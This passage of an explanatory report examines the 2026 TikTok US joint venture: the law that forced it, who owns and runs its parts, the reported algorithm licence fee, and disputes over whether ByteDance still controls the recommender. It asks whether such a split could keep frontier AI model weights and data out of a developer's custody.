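# The TikTok Joint Venture as a Model for Keeping AI Model Weights and Data Out of a Developer's Control

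## What did US law demand of TikTok, and why compare it with AI models?

TikTok is an app for making and watching short videos, with about 170 million users in the United States. Until January 2026 it belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. US officials had argued for years that this allowed the Chinese government to obtain Americans' personal data and influence what they watched. In 2024 Congress passed a law that allowed the app to stay in the country only if ByteDance gave up control. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC (the joint venture), took over the US app. It divides what ByteDance used to hold alone among ByteDance, outside investors and the software company Oracle.

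The company that trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, normally owns it, decides who may use it and keeps the files. The TikTok deal separated similar powers under legal pressure, so it is a natural place to start when asking whether a government could do the same with an AI model.

### How the dispute began

ByteDance entered the US market by buying Musical.ly, a Shanghai company with a video app similar to TikTok, for $1 billion in 2017, according to the National Law Review's *POTUS Uses CFIUS to Unwind TikTok Deal* (2020). It merged the two apps and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018.

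The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of cabinet members and other senior officials led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. It apparently did not review ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly before the sale closed, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020). CFIUS did not send ByteDance a questionnaire until 2019. By then Musical.ly had been merged into TikTok, so undoing the purchase meant splitting a running service. In August 2020 the committee referred the case to the President with a unanimous recommendation, according to *Statement by Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the President’s Decision* (2020).

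President Trump's order of 14 August, *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Federal Register, 2020), then gave ByteDance 90 days to give up every asset, wherever located, that supported TikTok's US operation, along with all data from its US users. ByteDance also had to certify that it had destroyed all copies of that data, and CFIUS could audit the destruction. Requiring destruction makes sense for anything made of information, because a company that sells its data but keeps a copy still has everything a spy would want from it.

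ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the case so that the Biden administration could look for a remedy short of a sale. *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the same court's later ruling on the 2024 law, describes the talks. Under TikTok's last draft, from August 2022, a separate subsidiary would run the US operation, and the government would approve its key managers. Oracle would store the data in the United States and inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine's. ByteDance could access personal data only under limited-access rules, but it could still receive two other classes of data, one of which was data users had made public. The government could order TikTok to shut down the platform in certain circumstances.

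The executive branch rejected the draft because some user data would still flow to China and ByteDance could still exert control over the US operation. Officials also did not trust the companies to comply in good faith, and lacked the visibility and resources to monitor them. TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway. It moved the US platform into Oracle's cloud, while a global team that included Chinese engineers kept developing the code. ByteDance therefore continued to shape the system Oracle hosted, and the government believed only a sale would fix that.

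### The two-part test

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the Act), which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The Act forbids app stores to distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies to host it, while a foreign adversary controls the app. This pressed ByteDance to sell TikTok but did not order it to. A company that violates the Act faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who reaches the app through the violation, or up to $850 billion for all 170 million users.

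The prohibition lifts once the app has gone through a "qualified divestiture". The definition, which stands with the rest of the Act in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires the President to find two things through an interagency process:

1. The transaction ends foreign-adversary control of the app.
2. The transaction rules out any operational relationship between the app's US operations and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. The Act gives two examples of such a relationship: cooperation on operating "a content recommendation algorithm", and an agreement on data sharing.

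The law's definition of control covers three categories: (1) a person or company that has its home, headquarters or main place of business in a foreign adversary country (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or is organized under that country's laws; (2) a company in which such persons own at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly; and (3) anyone subject to the direction or control of either. The 20 percent threshold shaped the deal, which left ByteDance with 19.9 percent. But under the third category, the joint venture would still count as controlled if it were subject to ByteDance's direction, even if ByteDance owned none of it.

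The ban on an operational relationship sets no numerical threshold, and the Act does not define the term beyond the two examples. Much therefore depends on the President's judgment, which a challenger has 90 days to contest in the D.C. Circuit.

### Two feared harms

The government defended the Act as protection against Chinese access to Americans' data and covert Chinese influence over what Americans see in their feeds. In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act on 17 January, two days before its prohibitions took effect. The Court based its decision only on the concern about data access.

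TikTok's draft agreement listed keystroke patterns, device contacts and calendars among the data TikTok collects. Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work, and the government worried that China could use the data to track federal employees, build files for blackmail and spy on companies. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do this because it had more efficient ways to get such information. The Court deferred to Congress without finding that any such abuse had happened. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, the justices wrote, Congress could reasonably infer that it might.

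A separate concern is that whoever controls the feed can covertly influence viewers by promoting one subject and burying another. A viewer who sees only their own feed is unlikely to notice. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a compelling reason for the law, but the Supreme Court left the point open. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, approved of that restraint, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion."

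The two worries are hard to separate in practice. The challengers argued that concerns about data could not justify a ban on cooperating over an algorithm. The Court answered that ByteDance trains the algorithm on the data it collects and, according to the government, had declined to stop sending US data to China for that purpose. Continuing to improve such a system requires fresh data, so a rule about the algorithm also partly governs the data.

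### A year of delay

TikTok went dark in the United States that weekend and came back almost at once, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The Act allows a single extension of up to 90 days, but only if the President certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. After returning to office, President Trump delayed enforcement by executive order four times, to 5 April, 19 June, 17 September and 16 December 2025.

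On 25 September, the President issued a fifth order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (White House, 2025). He found that the planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the final agreements, and he gave them 120 more days. He based this finding on four grounds: foreign-adversary owners would hold less than 20 percent; the joint venture would control the algorithm, the code and content moderation; sensitive US data would be stored in a cloud run by an American company; and "trusted security partners" would monitor software updates and data flows and retrain the recommendation models. He also rewrote his 2020 order, removing the demand that ByteDance hand over assets and data and replacing the clause on certified destruction of copies with a general one on verification.

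The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the 120 days ran out, as Axios reported in *TikTok divestiture deal closes*. According to Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 percent, and Oracle is the trusted security partner that helps review the code. The joint venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance, and critics dispute whether that is compatible with the Act. Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), relaying the US news outlet of that name, reported that TikTok representatives are due at a House committee roundtable on 15 December 2026 to answer questions about Chinese influence on the algorithm.

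### Recommenders, weights and training data

The algorithm in question is a recommender, a system that predicts what a user will watch and ranks items accordingly. According to the D.C. Circuit, TikTok's recommender picks a pool of candidate videos for each user, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them by their likely appeal. Each video a user watches, account they follow or comment they leave gives the system more data for its predictions.

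A toy version makes it easier to see where the learning sits. Suppose a recommender scores a cooking video with this formula:

score = *w*₁ × (share of cooking videos the viewer finishes) + *w*₂ × (share of the viewer's friends who liked this one)

If a viewer finishes 90 percent of cooking videos and 20 percent of their friends liked this one, then with *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, the score is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. The formula is code that an engineer can read. The numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights, which the system learns through training. It predicts past viewing, compares its predictions with what people actually watched, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The records of past viewing are the training data. Raising *w*₂ to 5 increases the score to 2.8 and moves the video up the feed without any change to the code.

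A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns on the same principle at a much larger scale. It trains mostly on text, its basic task in training is to predict the next fragment of that text, and its weights are many billions of numbers. The weights and the code to run them make up the model, so anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can use it without asking the developer.

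### Ownership, control and custody

Ownership, control and custody can be held by different parties. Suppose a bakery has a famous bread recipe. The founder owns the recipe and takes the profits. A hired manager has control and decides what to bake each day. A bank has custody of the recipe card and opens its vault only to people on an agreed list. If the founder keeps a photocopy at home, the bank still has custody, but not exclusive custody, and the founder can open a second bakery at any time.

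Custody of model weights means possessing the machines that store the files and the cryptographic keys that unlock them. A custodian is a party other than the developer that has custody of weights or data and decides who may access them.

A 2022 law bars from federal devices any version of TikTok from ByteDance or from an entity "owned by ByteDance Limited". *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the ban does not cover the joint venture's app, because "owned" means a controlling stake and ByteDance holds only 19.9 percent. But for the facts about who controls the data and how the venture protects it, the opinion relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. A share register can show outsiders who owns a company, but they need another way to check control and custody,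 which depend on what people and machines do from day to day.

### Whom might custody guard against?

Could a division like TikTok's keep a frontier model's weights and training data in the custody of someone other than its developer, and could outsiders verify that it does? The answer depends largely on whom the custodian has to stop.

The TikTok case concerns a foreign parent company whose government can compel it to cooperate. But the parent is easy to identify, and US authorities have some leverage over it because it signs contracts and wants revenue from American users.

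A reckless developer may have no foreign ties. It might release a model, or keep training one, despite signs of danger because a rival is close behind. A captured developer is one whose decisions are now controlled by others, perhaps a few insiders or a government agency, while the company looks the same from outside. In either case, the custodian would have to refuse access to the people who built the model and know best how it works. The Act offers no precedent for that because it applies only where a foreign adversary has control.

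The developer and the custodian both want to keep thieves from taking the weights. But some thieves don't need the weights, because they can distill a model by training their own on its outputs. *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers* (Bangura, 2026) reported OpenAI's concern that a server deal between Microsoft and ByteDance could help Chinese firms distill its models. The chairman of the House committee on China also objected to Microsoft's dealings with ByteDance, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Even if a custodian guarded the weights perfectly, a customer who asked the model enough questions could still obtain much of their value.

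## Who owns, runs and profits from what in the joint venture?

The joint venture contains only part of TikTok's American business. It grew out of TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), a unit TikTok set up under Project Texas, its earlier plan for protecting US data. The new structure largely follows that plan, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, except that outside investors now own most of the shares.

When the parties signed in December 2025, Caixin's *ByteDance Strikes Deal to Keep TikTok Online in U.S* (2025) described the venture as overseeing only part of TikTok's US operations. ByteDance kept other parts, including some that bring in money. The shareholder list is therefore a poor guide to who runs each part of the app, and especially to who collects the income.

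### The shareholders

Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, are the "managing investors" and own 15 percent each. ByteDance owns 19.9 percent. Eight other investors share the remaining 35.1 percent, and Silver Lake's announcement names them:

- Dell Family Office, the investment firm of the computer maker Michael Dell
- Alpha Wave Partners, an investment firm in New York
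- Revolution, a venture capital firm in Washington
- Vastmere Strategic Investments, an affiliate of the trading firm Susquehanna
- Merritt Way, which partners of the investment firm Dragoneer control
- Via Nova, an affiliate of the investment firm General Atlantic
- Virgo LI, the investment arm of a foundation that Yuri and Julia Milner established
- NJJ Capital, the family office of the French telecommunications entrepreneur Xavier Niel

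A month before closing, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sent staff a memo that divided the company into blocks of 50, 30.1 and 19.9 percent, according to Ortutay (2025), in *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX*. These figures match the split at closing but group the investors differently. The 50 percent block combines the managing investors' 45 percent with 5 percent for other new investors. The 30.1 percent block belongs to "affiliates of certain existing ByteDance investors", in the memo's words as relayed by TechInformed. Together, that block and the other new investors' 5 percent make up the 35.1 percent that the eight smaller investors hold.

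Axios listed Dell's family office, Alpha Wave and Revolution among the new investors. That would leave the other five holding the 30.1 percent, although the announcement doesn't give individual stakes for any of the eight.

Half of the venture belongs either to ByteDance (19.9 percent) or to affiliates of firms that already own part of ByteDance (30.1 percent). This does not by itself breach the Act's 20 percent threshold, which counts only owners from foreign adversary countries, and some of these investors are American. But the investors behind the 30.1 percent have money on both sides of the deal, which affects how hard they would want to bargain with ByteDance.

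Suppose a firm owns 10 percent of the venture and 10 percent of ByteDance. If the venture pays ByteDance an extra $100, the firm loses $10 through the venture and gets back about $8 through ByteDance. It doesn't get back the full $10 because ByteDance also bears a fifth of the venture's loss. Oracle, which has no stake in ByteDance, would lose $15 on the same payment and recover nothing.

The dealmakers took some conflicts of interest seriously, though ties to ByteDance evidently did not disqualify an investor. In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was to help lead the investor group. Axios reported that the terms later changed, partly because of conflicts such as the firm's ties to Meta, which competes with TikTok and has Marc Andreessen on its board.

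### The board and the managers

Seven directors govern the venture, including a senior executive from each managing investor: Egon Durban, co-chief executive of Silver Lake; Kenneth Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle; and David Scott, chief strategy and safety officer at MGX. Mark Dooley is a managing director at Susquehanna. Timothy Dattels advises TPG Global, an investment firm not listed among the shareholders. Raul Fernandez runs the technology services company DXC Technology and is the only director labeled independent in the announcement.

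Chew holds the seventh board seat and is still chief executive of TikTok's global business. ByteDance was to appoint one of the seven directors, according to TechChannel News' *ByteDance partners Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX to run TikTok’s US app*, and Chew is presumably its choice.

Chew's seat on the board is one of the grievances in a lawsuit against the President in the D.C. Circuit. The petitioners are a shareholder in Google's parent company, a shareholder in Meta, and an anonymous former employee of a ByteDance company in the United States. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, argues that Chew's role as a director amounts to an operational relationship with ByteDance, because he can help choose senior staff, approve budgets and dividends, and oversee legal compliance.

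Chew has one of the seven votes, so he cannot decide any of this alone. But directors normally see a company's confidential plans, so he could learn them even when the other six outvote him.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave more weight to the limits on ByteDance's power as a shareholder. Relying on the letter from the venture's general counsel, it concluded that ByteDance has too few votes to change the board's membership or the security rules. This constrains ByteDance as a minority owner, but it does not limit any influence ByteDance has apart from its votes, such as from supplying something the venture cannot do without.

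Fernandez chairs the board's security committee. The only other member the announcement names is Scott, who works for MGX, which is backed by a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. The Act allows this because the Emirates are not a foreign adversary under it. Still, the venture was designed to keep a foreign government out, and it has given a security post to an executive of a fund with links to a different one.

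One of the board's first decisions was to appoint Adam Presser as chief executive. Will Farrell became chief security officer. Both had worked at TikTok and its data security unit. Before that, Presser worked at the media company WarnerMedia and Farrell at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Their experience probably made the handover easier, since few outsiders know how TikTok's systems work. It also means the two people most responsible for keeping ByteDance out used to work for a company ByteDance owned.

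Outsiders can find it hard to tell which company to hold responsible. When senators asked about reports that TikTok had withheld a safety measure from American users, they addressed their U.S. Senate letter (2026) to both chief executives, Chew at TikTok Inc. and Presser at the joint venture.

### The division of work

The announcement gives the joint venture four jobs:

1. **Data protection.** The venture protects US users' data and runs the privacy and cybersecurity program.
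2. **Algorithm security.** It retrains, tests and updates the recommender on US data.
3. **Software assurance.** It reviews the apps' source code on an ongoing basis, with help from Oracle.
4. **Content moderation.** It decides which content the US app forbids and enforces those rules.

The same safeguards cover the video editor CapCut, the social app Lemon8 and several other ByteDance products in the United States.

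ByteDance still owns TikTok's global business, which keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing and runs them through its own US companies. The global business also keeps "product interoperability", the connections that let users in the US and other countries see each other's videos.

Three companies are involved when someone in Ohio watches a TikTok video about running, sees an advertisement for shoes and buys a pair in the app. The joint venture decides whether the video is allowed, and the recommender it operates puts the video in the feed. Oracle's servers hold the record that the person watched it. A ByteDance company manages the advertising and the shop.

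| Function | Who decides | Who holds the asset | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US user data | Joint venture | Oracle, in its US cloud | Oracle, as a paid technology supplier |
| Recommender | Joint venture retrains and updates it | ByteDance owns it; Oracle's cloud holds the US version | ByteDance, through a reported licence fee |
| Content moderation | Joint venture | Joint venture | Nobody directly; it is a cost |
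| Software assurance | Joint venture, with Oracle's help | Joint venture and Oracle have access to the code | Terms not public |
| Advertising and marketing | TikTok's global business | TikTok's global business | Reportedly ByteDance; any share for the venture is not public |
| E-commerce | TikTok's global business | TikTok's global business | Reportedly ByteDance; any share for the venture is not public |
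| Interoperability | TikTok's global business | TikTok's global business | Nobody directly |

Oracle, which appears in several rows, helps inspect the venture and earns money from it as both a supplier and a shareholder. Its chief executive, Clayton Magouyrk, told investors in March 2026 that Oracle's revenue from supplying technology to TikTok was continuing as before and that Oracle would also record its share of the venture's earnings, according to CEOInterviews' *Clayton Magouyrk on TikTok investment*.

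It is less settled than the table suggests who retrains the recommender. The President's order of September 2025 assigned retraining of the recommendation models to trusted security partners, while the announcement assigns it to the venture. In *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS*, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked Oracle in May 2026 whether it would retrain the algorithm or check that the venture had done so.

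The announcement also does not assign the development of new features, a large part of a social app's business, to either company. The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* allege that ByteDance and the venture approve features jointly, and cite the decision, shortly after the deal closed, to let the app collect users' precise location again. They also allege that the venture depends on ByteDance's legal, human resources, privacy and audit staff, and on its internal software for tasks as ordinary as expense claims.

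Some of these allegations are easier to check than others. The petitioners point out that Apple's and Google's app stores list TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, as the publisher of the US app, and that the app has the same identification number in Apple's US store as in its stores for Russia, Iraq, Serbia and Pakistan. Anyone with a browser can check both claims. But a shared listing proves less than the petitioners suggest, because the same app can connect to different servers and recommenders depending on the country.

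The staffing allegations concern the venture's internal workings, and Ballou says the former employee has detailed information about them. This person lost a job in the reorganization and holds ByteDance stock units, which the petition contends lost value because of the deal. Those are reasons to treat the allegations with caution, although former employees are often the only people who both know such things and are free to talk about them.

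The most important allegation in the petition is that ByteDance receives aggregated US data, meaning totals and averages, for advertising and e-commerce. Advertisers pay to reach particular kinds of people, so whoever runs the advertising needs to know something about the viewers. According to the petition, the venture's data scientists are mostly new and write their searches of US data together with ByteDance staff, some of whom are in China, and the results often go back to ByteDance.

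The venture's general counsel had assured the government that ByteDance's staff and systems may not directly access or retrieve data from the secured US environment. Both accounts could be true, because an employee of the venture could run the search and send the totals to a colleague at ByteDance without anyone at ByteDance entering the environment directly. Aggregated data is much less useful for tracking one federal employee, which was among the fears behind the Act, but quite useful for learning what Americans watch and buy. Leaving the advertising with ByteDance therefore created a lasting commercial reason to send it information from the secured environment.

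### The price

The deal valued the venture at about $14 billion. Vice President JD Vance gave that figure in September 2025, and a source confirmed it to Axios when the deal closed.

Oracle's accounts provide some support for the $14 billion valuation. In March 2026 the company disclosed a stake worth roughly $2 billion (Singh, 2026, *Oracle's stake in TikTok US joint venture is worth roughly $2 billion*). The stake makes up most of a $2.2 billion item in the filing, according to Net Influencer's *Oracle Discloses $2B Stake in TikTok U.S. Joint Venture*. This is consistent with the valuation, since 15% of $14 billion is $2.1 billion. However, Oracle uses the equity method of accounting, which initially records a stake at the price paid. The filing is therefore evidence of that price, but little evidence of what the business would fetch in an open sale.

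The price was low by most measures. It is roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from US advertising in a year, according to Axios. The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* put it at 1.4 times annual sales, which implies sales of about $10 billion. They compare this with about eight times for YouTube and ten for Instagram. Analysts had valued TikTok's US business at $35 billion to $50 billion, according to *Trump’s TikTok deal won’t cut off China’s algorithm* (Oreskovic, 2025).

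The petitioners blame favouritism, alleging that the administration turned away a $20 billion bid from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt and chose investors who had supported the President politically or done business with his family's companies. Oreskovic gave a commercial explanation, that the price makes sense for ByteDance only if the venture also pays it a licence fee, so that ByteDance accepts less money at the start in return for later income. The two explanations could both be true, since a licence fee would explain a low price but not the choice of buyers.

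A third possibility is that the investors bought less than the analysts were valuing. Reuters reported in September 2025, and again in a July 2026 story carried by Hiru News, that ByteDance would keep ownership of TikTok's US business operations but cede control of the data, content and algorithm. A company that guards the data and runs the recommender but doesn't own the advertising business would be worth less than TikTok's US business as a whole.

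### The licence fee

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported in September 2025 that the venture would pay ByteDance 20 percent of revenue and up to 50 percent of profits for the algorithm. Oreskovic relayed these terms and the warning that much about the agreement could still change.

Suppose the venture takes in 100 in a year and spends 60 on everything except the licence, leaving a surplus of 40. ByteDance first collects its licence fee, which is charged on revenue and comes to 20. The remaining 20 is profit, and ByteDance's 19.9 percent shareholding entitles it to about 4 of that. In total, ByteDance receives about 24 of the 40, or 60 percent. The three managing investors, who hold 45 percent of the shares and three board seats, receive 9 between them.

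Because the fee comes out of revenue before anyone counts the profit, ByteDance's portion grows as the business becomes less profitable:

| Per 100 of revenue | Other costs of 40 | Other costs of 60 | Other costs of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus before the fee | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Licence fee | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| ByteDance's 19.9 percent of the rest | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| ByteDance's total | 28 | 24 | 20 |
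| ByteDance's portion of the surplus | 47% | 60% | 100% |

If *m* is the surplus as a fraction of revenue, ByteDance receives 0.2 from the fee and 0.199 × (*m* − 0.2) from its shares. Dividing the sum by *m* gives its portion of the surplus:

portion = 0.199 + 0.160 / *m*

ByteDance therefore gets more than half of the surplus unless the surplus exceeds about 53 percent of revenue, which few companies achieve. If other costs rose to 90 on revenue of 100, the venture would lose 10 after paying the fee, and ByteDance would still collect its 20.

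In the example, costs are 60, so the fee halves shareholders' profit from 40 to 20. Buyers who pay a fixed multiple of profit would then offer half as much, so a price of $14 billion with the fee would correspond to $28 billion without it. Roughly, then, such a fee could explain much but not all of the gap between the price and the analysts' estimates.

These figures leave out the reported "as much as 50 percent of profits" because the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean a second payment out of what remains after the fee. In the original example, ByteDance would then receive 20, plus 10, plus about 2 on its shares, or 80 percent of the surplus. It could also mean a cap on everything ByteDance receives, which would limit the total to 20, or half the surplus.

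It is also unclear whose revenue the 20 percent applies to. The example assumes that the venture collects the app's income. If ByteDance's own companies collect the advertising and shopping income, as the Reuters report suggests, the venture's revenue might be much smaller, perhaps only a payment for its services. ByteDance would then depend less on the licence fee, because it would already own the most profitable part of the business.

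Under any of these readings, a company with a fifth of the shares and one director in seven could receive half or more of the money. A contract can assign equity, control and income to different parties. This matters for frontier AI because a developer would resist losing custody of its weights much less if it kept most of the income from them, and a government could in principle offer that bargain. The drawback is that the former owner keeps a strong interest in how the asset is used, and usually some commercial contact with the people who now hold it.

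It is still unknown how closely the final contract follows the reported terms. The percentages come from anonymous sources who spoke four months before the deal closed, and nothing comparable to Oracle's filing supports them. In *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026), sent to Presser on 29 May, Senator Markey was still asking for a copy of the licence agreement. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy of the source code once and for all, or whether the licence gives it a continuing role in overseeing the code.

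## Does ByteDance still control the recommendation algorithm?

ByteDance owns the recommendation algorithm, and the joint venture uses it under licence and retrains it on American data. The government says the joint venture now controls the algorithm, but the petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* call the separation a sham. No court has ruled on the dispute.

The question is hard to answer partly because people use "algorithm" to mean the recommender's design, code, weights and settings all at once. Retraining changes some of these and leaves the rest as ByteDance made them.

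### What retraining changes

A recommender in a large app usually makes several predictions about each video and then combines them. Suppose it estimates the chance that a viewer will finish a video and the chance that they will share it, and ranks videos like this:

score = (chance of finishing) + 5 × (chance of sharing)

If a feed scores each clip by adding the chance that a viewer finishes it to 5 times the chance that the viewer shares it, a comedy clip with an 80 percent chance of being finished and a 2 percent chance of being shared scores 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. A political clip with chances of 50 and 10 percent scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so it goes first. If an engineer changes the 5 to a 2, the comedy clip scores 0.84 and the political clip 0.70, so the comedy clip goes first.

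The model learns to estimate the two chances from records of past viewing, so retraining it on US data changes those estimates. But people choose the 5 based on how much they want sharing to count, and retraining does not change it. Whoever sets such numbers can change what millions of people watch without changing the model's weights. In 2021, The New York Times described an internal TikTok document that contained a formula of this general form. The joint venture's current formula is not public.

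The table separates the parts of a recommender. The middle column is partly inference, since the licence agreement is not public either.

| Part | Where it probably comes from | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the design of the models and how they connect | ByteDance, under the licence | That ByteDance owns the algorithm, but not which version it handed over |
| Source code | ByteDance wrote the original | The joint venture and Oracle review it; who writes new code is in dispute |
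| Features: the facts about viewers and videos that the models use | ByteDance at first; the joint venture may have changed them | No list for the US version |
| Objective: what the models predict and how the predictions combine | ByteDance at first; the joint venture may have changed it | Nothing specific to the US version |
| Weights | Relearned from US user data | That retraining is under way, but not its starting point or extent |
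| Later updates | Either company | Whether the licence includes them is unknown |

The starting point matters because "retraining" can mean training from random weights or continuing to train ByteDance's weights on new data. In the second case, suppose a weight starts at 2, training on US data moves it toward 1, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After *n* rounds the weight is 1 + 0.9ⁿ. It is 1.59 after five rounds, with more than half of the original gap remaining, and about 1.005 after fifty.

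In a real model, retraining on US data may barely change the weights that matter only for rare subjects, because few US records involve those subjects. If someone had trained the old model to suppress such a subject, ordinary retraining might not undo it.

Starting from random weights would help, but the viewing records still reflect the old recommender's choices, because people can watch only what the app shows them. If the old recommender rarely showed videos about a strike, few people watched them, and a new model trained on those records will predict that such videos attract little interest. Engineers can correct for this by showing some viewers a random selection of videos and training the model on their reactions. The joint venture has not said publicly whether it does this.

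### Why a licence and not a sale

In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US assets, China's commerce and science ministries updated their list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. The additions included personalized recommendation services based on data analysis, a description that fits TikTok's recommender.

According to CBS News, the Chinese government later vowed to block a sale of the algorithm, a move that would have forced a buyer to rebuild it. Lawyers for TikTok and ByteDance told the D.C. Circuit that a rebuild was "not remotely feasible" under the Act's restrictions. They wrote that thousands of engineers had developed the platform's millions of lines of code over multiple years.

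A licence offered a way around both obstacles. China's export rules still applied, since they cover licensing and technical services, but a licence let ByteDance keep ownership, go on using the same technology in its other apps, and limit what the joint venture did with it. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, described a consensus with the United States that included licensing the algorithm. On the day the deal closed, President Trump thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal", in a post quoted in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*.

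If improved versions of the algorithm also count as exports, the joint venture may need a Chinese ministry's permission to receive them, which would give Beijing some leverage over the company's main product. Chinese approval of the deal is not, however, evidence that Beijing influences the feed.

### The case that control has passed

The government's case begins with *Executive Order 14352* of September 2025, in which President Trump found that the deal puts "the operation of the algorithms and code" under the joint venture's control and rules out any operational relationship with ByteDance. The word "operation" matters because a company can operate software that someone else owns. But the order doesn't mention a licence, so it doesn't explain how a licence fits with the ban on cooperation over the algorithm.

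The President reached these findings after a review led by the Vice President. Participants included the National Security Council, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Treasury, Justice and Commerce departments. These officials may have seen terms that resolve the critics' objections, but their recommendations are not public, so outsiders know only the conclusion.

ByteDance could own the algorithm's design and still be unable to alter an American's feed if it delivered a copy that the joint venture runs in Oracle's cloud, and the joint venture inspects every change. Similarly, a hospital can run licensed software on its own servers without letting the vendor see patients' records or alter the program, as long as the hospital decides which updates to install.

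The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a fuller defence of the joint venture's independence on 16 July 2026. The White House had asked only whether federal employees could use TikTok on their work devices. The 2022 ban applies to versions "developed or provided by" ByteDance or a company it owns.

The app looks and works as it did before, but the lawyers first read the name "TikTok" in light of the words around it, to mean a version that ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides. They reasoned that the ban could otherwise reach an unrelated copycat. They then concluded that ByteDance does not provide the app, because the joint venture supplies it to users from day to day.

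The joint venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, had written that the company was "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommendation algorithm on US data. The lawyers reasoned that the joint venture was therefore revising the app's most critical component, so it would be inaccurate to attribute the current codebase to ByteDance.

This is the weakest step in the opinion. Retraining changes weights, and a company can retrain a recommender every day without changing its code. Updating may well involve new code, but the lawyers did not establish how much of it the joint venture had written or whether ByteDance had helped. Even if the joint venture revised part of the algorithm, ByteDance would still have written the original. The lawyers also did not discuss the licence.

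That left the possibility that ByteDance "owned" the company behind the app. The lawyers gave three reasons for reading the word as a controlling stake:

- In ordinary speech, nobody calls a small shareholder the owner of a large company. People think of Mark Zuckerberg as Meta's owner because his special shares give him control.
- The 2024 Act tolerates foreign-adversary stakes below 20 percent, and two laws about the same app should use the same idea of ownership.
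- Congress wanted to stop disclosures to China, and a minority shareholder cannot overturn the security policies that a board majority has adopted.

They acknowledged that Congress might have wanted a stricter rule for government devices, since the 2022 law has no exception for a qualified divestiture. They wrote that comparing the two laws "could point in either direction".

The reading of "owned" is plausible for a company's shares, but it does not establish who controls the algorithm. The Act's separate test on operational relationships therefore matters. The Office of Legal Counsel took the President's finding on that test as given.

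The lawyers also cautioned that their understanding of ownership "could be called into question" if the facts did not show that American investors really control the joint venture. Those facts came from Tirol's letter of 6 March 2026. The office had advised on 3 February that the ban would no longer apply if the security risks had gone, and on 10 March it advised that they had gone. The lawyers described the joint venture as "wholly controlled by American interests", although one of the three investors they named as its owners, MGX, is from Abu Dhabi. This error has no bearing on China, but it does not suggest that the lawyers checked the facts closely.

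On 10 August the White House budget director acted on the opinion, withdrawing the 2023 guidance that had kept TikTok off federal devices in a memo of a few sentences (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The lawyers had stressed that each agency could still ban the app for its own reasons.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the lawyers' reasoning in its headline as a ruling that "owned" no longer means "owned". The site had long dismissed the campaign against TikTok as a moral panic, and it objected that the official concerns had vanished once the President's friends held a controlling stake.

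### The case that ByteDance still has a hand in it

The Act's test rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The petitioners made the licence central to their case from their first filing, on 5 March 2026, in which they argued that ByteDance's continued ownership of the algorithm helped to "subvert the very purpose" of the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity*.

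The strength of this argument depends on what counts as cooperation. On a broad reading, the licence itself counts, because the two companies have obligations to each other for as long as it lasts. On a narrow reading, cooperation over the "operation" of an algorithm means helping to run it, so ByteDance could deliver the code once and have no further contact. The narrow reading fits the word "operation" better, but the Act requires the deal to *preclude* cooperation, so it is not enough that none is taking place. If the licence lets ByteDance send updates or advise on changes, the joint venture would struggle to meet this requirement even on the narrow reading.

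The petitioners go further and allege that cooperation is happening now. After the former employee approached Ballou, their lawyer, they added a series of claims in the amended petition. Three of them bear on the recommender:

- The joint venture has too few engineers to run the app, so ByteDance's staff maintain and develop it.
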